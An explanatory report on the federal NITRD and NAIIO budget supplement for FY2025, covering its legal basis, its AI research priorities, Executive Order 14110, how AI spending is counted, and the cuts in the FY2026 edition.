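# The NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget

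## What the supplement is and how it is made

The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) is a report to Congress on US government research in computing, networking and artificial intelligence. NITRD is the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program, which coordinates federal computing research across agencies. NAIIO is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, a White House office that coordinates federal AI work. The council released the supplement on November 27, 2024, eight weeks into fiscal year (FY) 2025, which began on October 1. According to the supplement, President Biden's FY2025 request for all NITRD research was $11.2 billion, including $3.3 billion for AI.

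The $11.2 billion is spread across the budgets of about two dozen agencies, each of which asks Congress for its own funds and spends them on its own programmes. More than 100 agencies and offices take part in NITRD, but only these report money to it. The supplement is useful mainly because it brings their amounts together. The President's budget sets out spending agency by agency, so someone who wanted the federal total for AI research would otherwise have to search through every agency's figures.

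### Who writes it

The White House coordinates science policy among agencies through the National Science and Technology Council. Its chair in 2024 was Arati Prabhakar, who also directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the President's science office. The supplement carries the names of two of the council's subcommittees, one for NITRD and one for machine learning and AI. Their members are officials of the agencies that fund the research, and several sit on both, including Susan Gregurick of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Kathleen Fisher of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The supplement is therefore the government's own account of its work, not an outside evaluation.

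The permanent staff of NITRD's National Coordination Office does much of the routine work. The office dates to September 1992 and supports the programme's planning, coordination, budget and assessment (Congressional Research Service, 2016). It also provides technical expertise and meeting space for the agencies, according to the release notice, NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology R&D Program and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024).

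OSTP set up NAIIO much later, in January 2021, days before the first Trump administration ended, according to ITPro's *White House launches AI Initiative Office*. By law, NAIIO supports the committee that coordinates AI research among agencies, acts as the government's point of contact on federal AI activities, and does public outreach. Karen Kornbluh was its director at the time of the FY2025 supplement.

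### The two laws behind it

The High-Performance Computing Act of 1991 created the programme that is now NITRD. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, the director of OSTP must send Congress an annual report "along with the President's annual budget request". Among other things, the report must:

- describe the categories into which the programme divides its research, and explain any change to them;
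- set out the relevant programmes and activities of each agency;
- give funding by agency and by category for the previous year, the current year and the year of the request;
- relate the objectives of each category to the programme's strategic plans;
- analyse progress toward the programme's goals, and the extent to which it has taken up the recommendations of its outside advisory committee.

The FY2025 supplement covers funding thoroughly but progress in much less depth. No chapter is devoted to analyzing progress, and the executive summary offers "examples of the significant impact" of coordination, which fall well short of an assessment.

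The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 added a second duty. (Some documents date the Act to 2021 because it became law on January 1 of that year, as part of a defence bill.) Within 90 days of each budget request, an interagency committee must report to 15 committees of Congress. Under the U.S. Code, the report must give a summarised budget for the AI Initiative, the set of federal AI activities that the Act established, for the year of the request and the year before. It must also break down the spending and describe the AI research institutes that agencies have set up under the Act. The reporting clause has no rule for deciding which spending counts as AI, and neither Act requires a separate total for research on AI safety. Both gaps make it harder to work out safety spending from the tables.

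The council meets both duties with one document. NITRD lists the FY2022 supplement, from December 2021, as the first to cover the AI Initiative.

### From priorities memo to publication

In August 2023, long before the FY2025 budget request reached Congress, OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget, issued a memo on the administration's research priorities for that year. Agencies then prepared their requests. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes the usual process for one agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST sends its request to its parent, the Commerce Department, which sends a request to OMB. The President then sends a budget to Congress, and the House and Senate consider it before appropriations become law. The cycles overlap, so in mid-2026 NIST was spending FY2026 money while Congress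 considered FY2027 and the administration prepared FY2028.

The 1991 Act adds a step for computing research: each agency must tell OMB which parts of its work contribute to NITRD's categories and how much of its budget request goes to each part. For FY2025 there were 12 categories, called Program Component Areas (PCAs). Standing groups of agency staff, called interagency working groups, coordinate the research in most PCAs.

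| Program Component Area | Subject | Working group |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Communication Networks and Systems | Wireless, optical and quantum networks | Large Scale Networking; Wireless Spectrum R&D |
| Artificial Intelligence | AI methods, safety and security, test data, evaluation | Artificial Intelligence R&D |
| Computing-Enabled Human Interaction, Communication, and Augmentation | How people work with computers, and with each other through them | None |
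| Computing-Enabled Networked Physical Systems | Computers that sense and control physical equipment | Same name |
| Cyber Security and Privacy | Protection of systems and personal data | Cyber Security and Information Assurance; Privacy R&D |
| Education and Workforce | Training in computing, and computing in education | None |
| Electronics for Networking and Information Technology | Microelectronics and nanoelectronics | None |
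| Enabling R&D for High-Capability Computing Systems | New kinds of high-end computer | High End Computing |
| High-Capability Computing Infrastructure and Applications | Supercomputers in use, and software for them | High End Computing |
| Intelligent Robotics and Autonomous Systems | Robots and autonomous machines | Same name |
| Large-Scale Data Management and Analysis | Storage, sharing and analysis of large datasets | Big Data |
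| Software Productivity, Sustainability, and Quality | Better ways to build and maintain software | None |

Two more working groups, on digital health and on information integrity, belong to no category, which brings the number of groups to 11.

The categories change as the field changes. AI became a category in FY2020, according to NITRD's budget page, and electronics became one in FY2022. Agencies also do AI research within projects that have a different main purpose. That money is counted under those projects' categories, so the AI category alone understates total AI research spending.

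President Biden sent the FY2025 request to Congress in March 2024, and the supplement followed eight months later. The council combined the agencies' figures for three budget years with programme descriptions organised by working group. These groups meet monthly to share information and hold annual planning meetings. Some of the text was written after the request, since it covers committees that the NITRD subcommittee set up in April and May 2024.

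Small slips in the supplement reflect its many contributors. In the AI chapter, a list of joint activities includes the same entry on the National AI Research Institutes twice, word for word. The supplement also attributes part of a change in defence spending to "an oversight" in what the Office of the Secretary of Defense had reported, which shows that the consistency of the totals depends on what agencies submit.

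The supplement came out three weeks after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election and months after the AI Act's 90-day deadline passed in June. The election probably did not affect the date, since NITRD published the three previous supplements at a similar time of year, on December 3, 2021, November 29, 2022 and November 16, 2023. It published the FY2019 and FY2020 editions somewhat earlier in the year, in August 2018 and September 2019.

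### Requested, enacted and actual

Each budget table covers three fiscal years. The FY2025 figures are *requested* amounts, which the President asked Congress to provide. The FY2024 figures are *enacted* amounts, for activities under the appropriations that Congress passed. The FY2023 figures are *actual* amounts, which the council defines as the final budget authority available for the year. Budget authority is legal permission to commit money, which an agency may pay out later, so the actual figures don't exactly measure cash spent, although the executive summary uses the phrase "actual spend". Supplemental funding, which Congress provides on top of regular appropriations, is listed in separate rows, and the council excludes it when calculating changes from FY2024 to FY2025.

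The executive summary measures growth in the two headline totals by comparing the FY2025 request with the FY2024 *request*. Elsewhere, the council compares the FY2025 request with what Congress *enacted* for FY2024. The two comparisons can give quite different impressions of the same programme.

### What the document contains

The main document runs to about 50 pages. The budget chapter comes first. It has one large table for all NITRD research and another for AI, both broken down by agency and category. Smaller tables cover advanced wireless research and the AI Institutes, which are research centres at universities. Another table gives the agencies' reasons for changes of more than $10 million. These explanations vary a lot in detail. DARPA names the individual programmes that are starting or ending, while NASA attributes its increase to small rises in two categories and small falls in two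 others.

The chapters on the working groups make up most of the rest. A typical chapter defines the research area, names the agencies involved, and matches some of their programmes to the administration's research priorities. It then gives the group's own strategic priorities and lists joint activities. The AI chapter has nine strategic priorities, which come from the 2023 update of the government's AI research plan. Each entry gives only a name, a sentence or so of description, and the initials of the agencies. For example, the AI chapter describes "Measurement and Evaluation Projects" only as "Coordinates AI technology evaluations" and lists five agencies. The entries don't include dollar amounts, so readers can't tell from them what a programme costs or how large it is.

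The supplement's four appendices are separate files. Appendix A is a roadmap of cybersecurity research projects, Appendix B covers the AI Institutes, and Appendix D lists acronyms. Appendix C, the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024), has the fullest inventory of programmes, sorted by the priority they serve ("IWG" stands for interagency working group). This appendix is the place to look for what agencies were doing under the heading of AI safety.

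The supplement reports what the President requested and what agencies were doing or planned to do. It does not appropriate money or require agencies to carry out research. Congress decides the funding and may ignore the request, as it did for much of FY2026. George Mason University reports that Congress rejected proposed cuts to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF) and funded both at around their FY2025 levels. Requested figures are therefore good evidence of an administration's intentions but fairly weak evidence of what agencies later spent.

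### The FY2026 supplement and the fate of NAIIO

In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The duty to report to Congress remained because it comes from the two Acts. The next edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), still cites both Acts as its legal basis.

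The supplement appeared in May 2026, a year after the administration sent the corresponding budget to Congress on May 2, 2025. By then Congress had settled FY2026 appropriations and the next budget was out. The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) is dated April 3. The government's nanotechnology programme was also late, publishing its FY2026 supplement on April 9, 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, *NNI Publishes Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request*, 2026).

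The FY2026 edition keeps the 12 categories and most of the budget tables but is much shorter. It replaces the working-group chapters and the inventory of programmes with general descriptions of research areas, and the agencies' explanations of large changes with a single paragraph. This is a loss for Congress, because the 1991 Act requires an account of each agency's programmes and activities, and general descriptions are a poor substitute for named programmes.

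The title also no longer includes NAIIO, and the machine learning and AI subcommittee is no longer listed as an author. It is hard to establish whether the office still functions. The U.S. Code still requires it, and the AI Initiative it serves does not expire until January 1, 2031. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in a review of requirements as of July 2025, still counted NAIIO among ten federal groups with a role in AI oversight or advice. No closure seems to have been announced publicly. The office's absence from the FY2026 supplement is weak evidence either way, because the document also omits the NITRD coordination office and names no officials except the council's chair and executive director. NAIIO may be dormant, or OSTP may have absorbed its work without announcing it.

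No FY2027 supplement appears to have come out. NITRD's list of supplements ended with FY2025 in July 2026, but it also lacked the FY2026 edition from two months earlier, so it is weak evidence. The AI Act's 90-day deadline for the FY2027 supplement passed in early July 2026, if the President's request went to Congress at about the same time as NSF's. Recent editions have all missed their deadlines by months.

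## How the 2023 plan and Executive Order 14110 shaped the AI priorities

The nine AI priorities in the FY2025 supplement come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update*, published in May 2023. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI later that year, on October 30. The order gave agencies many new research tasks, which the council placed under the existing priorities.

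### The nine strategies of the 2023 plan

The plan sets out the research problems the government wants its agencies to concentrate on and leaves regulation to other documents. The council had published earlier versions in 2016 and 2019, and in February 2022 OSTP asked the public for comments on a new one. More than 60 organisations and individuals replied, and many endorsed the existing approach. Most replies dealt with the ethical, legal and societal effects of AI or with its safety and security, the subjects of Strategies 3 and 4.

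The 2023 plan kept the eight strategies from 2019 and added a ninth, on international collaboration. The new strategy covers trustworthy AI as a shared international aim, global standards, exchanges of expertise, and AI development that benefits other countries too.

The council also revised the older strategies. In 2019 the first called for long-term investment in AI research, and the council changed this to "fundamental and responsible" AI research. It also asked for ways to measure and manage the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The plan came out five months before the order, and it already discusses GPT-4 and similar large models by name and calls for research on their fabrications, biases and resistance to attack.

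The table gives the strategies with the number of programme entries in Appendix C under each corresponding priority.

| Strategy in the 2023 plan | Main subjects | Entries in Appendix C |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make long-term investments in fundamental and responsible AI research | Learning, reasoning, perception, robots, hardware | 41 |
| 2. Develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration | Teams of people and AI systems, and measures of their performance | 28 |
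| 3. Understand and address the ethical, legal, and societal implications of AI | Fairness, bias, privacy, explainability | 24 |
| 4. Ensure the safety and security of AI systems | Testing and verification, protection from cyberattack | 17 |
| 5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for AI training and testing | Data, computing power, test facilities | 30 |
| 6. Measure and evaluate AI systems through standards and benchmarks | Technical standards, evaluation methods | 13 |
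| 7. Better understand the national AI R&D workforce needs | Education, training, recruitment | 35 |
| 8. Expand public-private partnerships to accelerate advances in AI | Joint work with companies and universities | 21 |
| 9. Establish a principled and coordinated approach to international collaboration in AI research | Joint research and standards work with other countries | 22 |

The AI working group adopted the 2023 plan's nine strategies as its priorities, as NITRD's page on the group shows, and the National Science and Technology Council printed them in the supplement almost unchanged. Six of the nine are identical. The sixth priority uses "AI technologies" instead of "AI systems", and the seventh and eighth each add a phrase, one about American leadership in AI and the other about strengthening the country's research.

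Appendix C has 231 entries under the nine priorities, but the counts are a poor measure of effort. NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program, which supports up to 2,300 students a year across science and engineering, is one entry, as is a Defense Department conference on AI and autonomy. Some programmes also appear under more than one priority. The Transportation Department's Exploratory Advanced Research Program is under Priorities 1, 3 and 5, and NSF's Regional Innovation Engines are under Priorities 1 and 8.

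The National Science and Technology Council also sorts its entries loosely. Those for international collaboration in AI research include NSF projects on sustainable materials and chemical sensors, whose descriptions don't mention AI. The budget tables don't provide a better measure. NITRD describes its AI accounts as aligned with the strategies of the 2019 plan, but the tables give no total for any one strategy.

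### Where the order appears

Executive Order 14110 covered research, immigration, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI. It assigned many of its technical tasks to NIST. At least five entries in the supplement's AI chapters and Appendix C cite the order by number, although one misprints it as "AI EI 14110". Several others don't cite it but match its provisions, sometimes using the same wording.

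| Work in the supplement or Appendix C | Lead or partner agencies | Section of the order | Cites the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative-AI companion to NIST's risk framework | NIST | 4.1 | Yes |
| Guidelines for red-teaming | NIST | 4.1 | Yes |
| Guidance on measuring and evaluating AI | NIST | 4.1 | Yes |
| Training of 500 new researchers by 2025 | NSF, Energy | 5.2 | Yes |
| Global AI Research Agenda | State, USAID, Energy, NSF | 11 | Yes |
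| Risk assessments for critical infrastructure | Homeland Security and others | 4.3 | No |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Health and Human Services, NIST | 4.4 | No |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | NIST | 4.4 | No |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | NSF and others | 5.2 | No |
| Guidelines on differential privacy | NIST | 9 | No |

NIST's risk framework is a voluntary guide to managing the dangers of AI systems, and the companion applies it to generative AI. The order directed NIST to write guidelines so that developers could red-team their own models, which means deliberately attacking them to find faults. The guidelines were especially for "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for powerful general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public safety.

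Two other tasks cite the order. NSF and the Energy Department were to expand existing training programs for scientists, and the Global AI Research Agenda was to guide AI research outside the United States. The November supplement describes both the agenda and NIST's generative-AI companion as still in development, although NIST had published the companion in July 2024 and the State Department and USAID had released the agenda that September.

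Among the entries that don't cite the order, the one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats has almost the same title as the order's Section 4.4. The entry on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much published data can reveal about any one person, repeats the order's unusual phrase "differential-privacy-guarantee protections". For DNA screening, NIST was to develop specifications and good practice for checking purchases from companies that make genetic material, so that a customer could not easily buy the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen. The risk assessments were the furthest along, as nine agencies had already sent the Department of Homeland Security their assessments of the use of AI in systems such as the electric grid.

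The National AI Research Resource is meant to give researchers outside the big technology companies access to computing power, data and models. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 had called for a study of the idea, and a federal task force had proposed a design in January 2023. The order gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot, which it did in January 2024. The supplement is inconsistent about how far the work had progressed. One entry calls the resource "a concept", while another describes a pilot involving eight federal agencies along with universities and companies.

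### How much the order changed

The order gave the working group more to do. NITRD's coordination office thanked the group in a newsletter from the period for its work implementing the order. There is much less evidence that the order changed the AI priorities.

The three NIST tasks that cite the order all come from its section on guidelines and standards for safe AI. Appendix C lists the companion under fundamental research, the red-teaming guidelines under public datasets, and the measurement guidance under partnerships with industry. None is under Priority 4, on safety and security. If the council had rebuilt its priorities around the order, it would probably have kept the three tasks together.

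The executive summary doesn't mention the order either. For the administration's priorities it cites the August 2023 memo, which is two months older than the order. The memo also supplies the headings for the examples in each working group's chapter. In the AI chapter there are seven:

- trustworthy AI that protects people's rights and safety;
- global security and stability;
- climate change;
- better health for everyone;
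- fewer barriers and inequities;
- industrial innovation and economic competitiveness;
- research in support of broad national aspirations.

The council applied these headings loosely. It put OMB's March 2024 policy on how agencies should use AI under the last one. The order had required that policy, but it is a management rule rather than a research programme.

The order had little time to affect the previous year's supplement, which NITRD (2023) released 17 days after the signing. NITRD's summary of that edition lists seven priorities from the FY2024 memo: pandemics, cancer, climate change, national security and technological competitiveness, equity, science education, and open science. AI was not a separate priority. According to the 2023 plan, the memo treated trustworthy AI as one of several important technologies within national security and competitiveness. AI's biggest rise in the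 administration's research priorities came in August 2023, before the order existed, when it moved to first on the list.

The order's effect is easier to see in the programmes. The work on the 500 researchers, the Global AI Research Agenda and the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced in November 2023, were all new since the FY2024 edition. Other tasks extended work already under way. NIST had published its risk framework in January 2023 and set up a public working group on generative AI that summer, months before the order called for a companion to the framework. Even on a generous count, entries that match the order make up a small minority of the 231. Most of the rest are standing programmes, such as NSF's core computing grants, or military and scientific projects with no obvious link to the order.

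Unchanged headings are fairly weak evidence that the research stayed the same. "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems" could cover almost any task the order might have set, and a presidential deadline can change an agency's work without changing its headings. But the plan and the memo had set the federal AI research agenda before the order was issued, which rules out the occasional claim that the order set it.

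### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This ended its instructions to agencies but not the research programmes that had their own funding and legal basis. For example, NSF continued the National AI Research Resource pilot. The revocation did not cancel the 2023 plan, which did not depend on the order.

In the executive summary of its FY2026 supplement, published in May 2026, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that the President's request for AI research "supports the priorities" of *America's AI Action Plan*. The White House released that plan in July 2025, two months after the request went to Congress, so the council must have matched the spending to the plan afterwards, at least in part.

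The new edition also has a different account of what federal AI research is for. In the FY2025 supplement, the AI category "advances responsible research in AI". In the FY2026 edition, the research complements industry's investments and is meant to "help achieve U.S. global dominance in AI". The council removed ethical, legal and societal implications from the definition of the category and replaced the nine priorities with six focus areas:

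- next-generation AI research;
- human-AI collaboration, now with the aim of raising productivity;
- security and resilience of AI systems;
- datasets, test facilities and training resources;
- standards, benchmarks and evaluation;
- partnerships, including international ones.

Most of these are recognisable from the 2023 plan. Strategies 8 and 9 have merged, and international work "must advance U.S. security, economic competitiveness, and global influence". The AI category no longer lists workforce needs separately, although the education category includes AI skills. Only Strategy 3 has no successor, though a little of its subject matter remains under human-AI collaboration, where the council mentions reducing the risks of AI, but alongside protecting free speech and "American values". Fairness and bias, which were central to Strategy 3, do not appear in the six descriptions.

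The FY2026 edition drops the word "safety" from the heading, and the threats that the council describes are mostly hostile ones: AI-driven cyberattacks, exposed data and manipulated models. But the council also calls for research on "interpretability, controllability, and steerability", which means understanding how AI systems reach their outputs and being able to direct or restrain them. The 2023 plan's summary of Strategy 4 mentioned none of these. It concentrated on testing, verification and cybersecurity, and put the related subject of explainability under Strategy 3. The FY2026 edition is therefore more explicit than its predecessor about research on controlling AI systems, but its descriptions name no programmes, so they don't show whether agencies fund more of it.

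The same subjects appear in the Action Plan, which calls for advances in interpretability, control and robustness, and for a "forthcoming" National AI R&D Strategic Plan to prioritize them. In April 2025, OSTP had asked for public comments on such a plan. The AI Initiative Act requires an update at least every three years, so a successor to the 2023 plan was due by May 2026. None appears to have come out by then. The AI chapter of the May 2026 supplement cites only the Action Plan, a policy document that covers data centres, exports and regulation as well as research.

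## How AI spending is counted and what was requested

Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed in February 2019, required consistent accounting of AI research spending across the government, according to NITRD. NITRD and the agencies responded by creating the AI category and tracking the AI work that agencies report in the other 11 categories.

### Core AI and the AI crosscut

NITRD calls the money in the AI category *core AI*. The *AI crosscut* is the AI portion of projects in the other categories.

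In the notes to its AI table, the National Science and Technology Council gives examples of core and crosscut AI. Core AI includes machine learning, general methods for machine vision, and algorithms for processing human language. The crosscut includes AI work within research on robots, data management, and how people interact with machines. Closely related work can fall into different categories. Chips optimised for neural networks are core AI, but general work on neuromorphic computing, which imitates the structure of the brain, is crosscut. Research on how an attacker might exploit flaws in an AI system's goals is core, while AI work within broader cybersecurity research is crosscut.

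For FY2025 the agencies requested $1,954.5 million for core AI and $1,361.6 million for the crosscut, a total of $3,316.1 million, or about 30% of the whole NITRD request. The other categories' totals already include the crosscut, so adding the AI total to them counts that money twice. The largest part of the crosscut, $493.0 million, is in data management and analysis.

A core project's whole budget counts as AI. For other projects, agencies report only the share that applies to AI, which the FY2026 edition calls the "AI-applicable fractions". The notes to the tables don't explain how an agency should estimate this share.

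NIH appears to use fixed percentages to estimate its AI spending. In all three years in the FY2025 supplement, its AI figures are 30.5% of its total spending on data management and 35.5% of its total spending on research on human interaction with computers. Such constant ratios would be unlikely if NIH had assessed its projects individually each year. Fixed percentages are a sensible shortcut for an agency with so many grants, but they don't reflect shifts towards AI within a category. NIH supplies 59% of the government's entire crosscut, so its method has a large effect on the national total.

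### Which agency spends the most

The table gives AI funding at the seven largest agencies, in millions of dollars. The last three columns combine core AI and crosscut funding but exclude supplemental funding.

| Agency | FY2025 core request | FY2023 actual | FY2024 enacted | FY2025 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 309.3 | 1,071.9 | 1,060.2 | 1,117.0 |
| NSF | 493.6 | 773.0 | 602.6 | 690.5 |
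| Defense Department, without DARPA | 233.2 | 316.0 | 367.9 | 362.3 |
| DARPA | 313.8 | 334.9 | 346.6 | 313.8 |
| Energy Department, without its nuclear security agency | 186.5 | 178.6 | 183.3 | 295.9 |
| Agriculture Department | 102.0 | 114.7 | 138.1 | 137.5 |
| NIST | 84.8 | 35.0 | 51.7 | 94.8 |
| All agencies | 1,954.5 | 3,121.9 | 2,977.5 | 3,316.1 |

NSF ranks first in core AI alone, and DARPA is slightly ahead of NIH. When the crosscut is added, NIH ranks first by a wide margin, with more than three times DARPA's total. NIH reports some AI in every category, as Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* points out, while DARPA reports all of its AI money as core.

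DARPA's crosscut of zero is hard to believe. The agency requested $772.9 million for electronics and $294.4 million for cybersecurity, and the table counts none of it as AI. DARPA also told the council that its data-management spending would fall by $21.0 million because several programmes were ending, including Machine Common Sense, which tried to give AI systems an everyday understanding of the world. DARPA's data category therefore included at least some AI research, but the AI table lists none for DARPA in that category. The true gap between NIH and DARPA is probably smaller than the published one, but the tables don't allow an estimate of the difference.

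The ranking also depends on how the council groups agencies. DARPA belongs to the Defense Department but reports its budget separately. With DARPA included, the department's core AI request was $547.0 million, more than NSF's. NIH, NSF or the Defense Department can therefore rank first, depending on how the table is read.

### How large the increase was

The 6.5% increase in the executive summary compares the FY2025 request with the $3.1 billion that President Biden had requested for FY2024. Agencies received less than that, and the FY2025 request was 11.4% above the $2,977.5 million enacted for FY2024. It was 6.2% above actual FY2023 spending of $3,121.9 million, or about 3% a year before inflation. The FY2023 figure leaves out $84.7 million in supplemental funding, and including it reduces the two-year increase to 3.4%.

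The 11.4% figure is the best guide to how much more the President wanted from Congress, but it doesn't reliably show growth in federal AI research, because FY2024 was a low year and a good part of the increase would only have reversed a decline. The clearest example is NSF, whose core AI funding fell from $537.7 million in FY2023 to $400.1 million in FY2024. The request of $493.6 million would have restored about two thirds of the loss.

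The supplement gives a lower figure for NSF's AI request than the White House did when the budget came out in March 2024. *Research and Development*, a chapter of that budget, put the agency's AI research at $729 million and called this a 10% increase over the amount enacted for FY2023. The supplement puts NSF's total AI request at $690.5 million, 11% below actual FY2023 spending. Most of the difference between the two percentages comes from the FY2023 figures. The budget chapter's percentage implies about $660 million for that year, while the supplement lists $773.0 million.

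The National AI Research Institutes, which NSF leads with several partner agencies, show a similar pattern. Their funding was $118.5 million in FY2023 and $69.0 million in FY2024, and the FY2025 request was $72.3 million. The council correctly describes the request as a 4.8% increase over FY2024, but it was 39% below FY2023. Most of the drop came from the Agriculture Department, whose contribution fell from $40 million to $4 million. Timing may explain some of this, since an agency can commit several years of an institute's funding at once. The institutes are prominent in federal descriptions of AI research, but their request equaled only about 2% of the AI total.

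### What the count leaves out

NITRD coordinates unclassified research, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2024) notes, so the AI total omits classified programmes. The National Security Agency and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, take part in NITRD, but neither has a row in the AI table. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office also takes part, but the council does not list it among the defence offices that reported budgets.

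The supplement lists $676.1 million in AI requests from DARPA and the rest of the Department of Defense, less than 1% of the $92.8 billion that the President requested for defence research and development. Most of the larger sum pays for work that has little to do with AI. But the count omits classified research and the department's own AI office, so it surely misses a substantial amount of AI spending. NITRD's web page confusingly describes the AI figures as "nondefense", although they include DARPA and the armed services.

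The count of civilian research is also uncertain. In the March 2024 budget chapter, the White House credited NIH with $1.6 billion for AI, nearly $500 million more than the supplement does for the same request. Neither document explains the gap. The larger figure may have come from a count by subject. NIH has used text mining since 2008 to sort its projects into research topics, and it publishes the total funding for each in *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026). A grant to study heart disease with machine learning could count as AI in such a system even if NIH did not regard it as computing research for NITRD's purposes.

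The two documents also give different figures for other agencies, and neither is consistently higher. The budget chapter lists $50 million for AI standards and tests at NIST, about half of the supplement's figure for all NIST AI research. For DARPA, the two amounts are almost the same, at $310 million and $313.8 million. Only the NIH discrepancy is large enough to substantially change the government's AI total, which would be about $3.8 billion with $1.6 billion for NIH.

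Both totals are far below what some in Congress wanted. In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, urged Congress to reach "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation" as soon as possible. The group took the number from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes ‘Emergency’ R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that in 2021 the commission estimated non-defence AI research spending at about $1 billion for FY2020 and proposed doubling it every year for five years.

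Without DARPA and the rest of the Defense Department, the FY2025 request comes to $2.64 billion, about a twelfth of the senators' goal. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the shortfall, because the senators defined AI innovation more broadly than NITRD does. Their priorities for emergency funding included semiconductor programmes, regional technology hubs, repairs to NIST's buildings and grants for election security, most of which would not count as AI research in the supplement. But no plausible change in definitions would close the $29 billion gap.

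### What happened to the money

Congress never passed regular appropriations for FY2025. By early December 2024, more than two months into the fiscal year, the House had passed four of the nine bills that fund research and the Senate had voted on none of them. After several short-term measures, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, which President Trump signed on March 15, 2025. It mostly carried the previous year's funding forward. NSF stayed at its FY2024 level of $9.1 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, and NIH stayed close to its FY2024 level (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The increases in President Biden's request therefore had little effect on what these agencies received.

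In the FY2026 supplement, the National Science and Technology Council estimates FY2025 AI spending at $4,191.3 million, $875 million more than the President had requested. The next table compares the two editions, in millions of dollars. The FY2024 enacted and FY2025 requested figures come from the FY2025 edition. The others come from the FY2026 edition, whose figures for FY2024 and FY2025 include supplemental funding.

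| | FY2024 enacted | FY2024 actual | FY2025 requested | FY2025 estimated | FY2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, AI | 1,060.2 | 1,270.1 | 1,117.0 | 1,264.9 | 748.2 |
| NSF, AI | 602.6 | 824.9 | 690.5 | 890.1 | 516.7 |
| Energy, AI (without nuclear security agency) | 183.3 | 407.5 | 295.9 | 560.2 | 448.6 |
| DARPA, AI | 346.6 | 322.3 | 313.8 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| All agencies, AI | 2,977.5 | 3,911.3 | 3,316.1 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |
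| All NITRD research | 10,409.4 | 11,218.1 | 11,179.4 | 11,631.1 | 7,832.1 |

Agencies have some freedom to move money towards AI, even when budgets are flat. Appropriations often cover research and other activities together, and the Congressional Research Service notes that research totals are generally known only after agencies divide up the money. Some of the increase is probably real, since the Energy Department's AI spending rose by more than a third between FY2024 and FY2025 in figures from the same edition of the supplement.

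But much of the increase seems to come from a wider count. The two editions differ by more than $930 million on AI spending in FY2024, a year for which Congress had already set the budgets. Supplemental funding accounts for little of this difference. When it is included in both editions, the later one's AI total for FY2024 is 30% higher, while its total for all NITRD research is only 6% higher. Agencies must have either shifted much of their computing research into AI during the year or applied the AI label to more of their existing work.

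The increase in NIH's reported AI spending for FY2024 between the FY2025 supplement and the next one seems to come from relabeling. Core AI spending is slightly lower in the later edition, and the whole increase is in the crosscut. The share of NIH's data-management research counted as AI rises from 30.5% in every year of the FY2025 supplement to 40.3% in every year of the next one. That change alone adds about $130 million to the FY2024 total without any new research. The Energy Department's core AI figure for FY2024 rises from $157.7 million to $291.6 million between the two editions. The department also moved more than $300 million between its two supercomputing categories, so reclassification may explain part of its AI increase too.

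President Biden's last request for AI research ($3.3 billion) and President Trump's FY2026 request ($2.8 billion) aren't directly comparable, because the FY2026 figure uses the wider count. The 15% difference between them therefore doesn't measure the size of the cut. Within the FY2026 edition, the request is 33% below the FY2025 estimate.

The administration proposed to cut total NITRD research by 33%, to $7.8 billion. AI would have been cut by the same proportion and kept its 36% share, which is hard to reconcile with the council's statement that the request prioritises AI. The claim is better supported by the split within the AI total, where core AI would have fallen by 22%, less than the 46% cut to the crosscut. NSF planned to cut its core AI research by a quarter and its crosscut by more than two thirds.

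The council attributes the reductions partly to efficiency savings and partly to a tendency for spending in high-priority areas to exceed the amounts requested. Recent figures show this tendency, but it can't explain cuts this large. NSF's computing research would have fallen by 57% as part of the administration's proposed 57% cut to the agency's entire budget, from $9.1 billion to $3.9 billion.

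Congress rejected the deepest of these cuts. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* reports that research funding for FY2026 rose by 3% at the Defense Department and 1% at NIH. The council's FY2026 tables still show only the President's request, with a footnote that final spending may differ. Actual AI spending in FY2026 was therefore probably well above $2.8 billion, but the government doesn't appear to have published a total.

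## What the supplement shows about safety and trustworthiness research

In Appendix C, the National Science and Technology Council lists 17 programmes and activities under Priority 4, "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems". Most concern autonomous machines or computer security. Only one mentions the powerful general-purpose models at the centre of public debate about AI safety. The council doesn't group the entries, but they fall roughly into five categories.

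| Subject | Entries | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Military and other autonomous systems | 6 | An autonomous Apache helicopter, target recognition, navigation, three DARPA programmes |
| Vehicle automation | 2 | Two Transportation Department centres of excellence |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 4 | An AI institute for cyber defence, aviation security, NSF's main cybersecurity programme, private data sharing |
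| NIST guidance and standards | 3 | Machine-learning security, secure software development, a report on standards |
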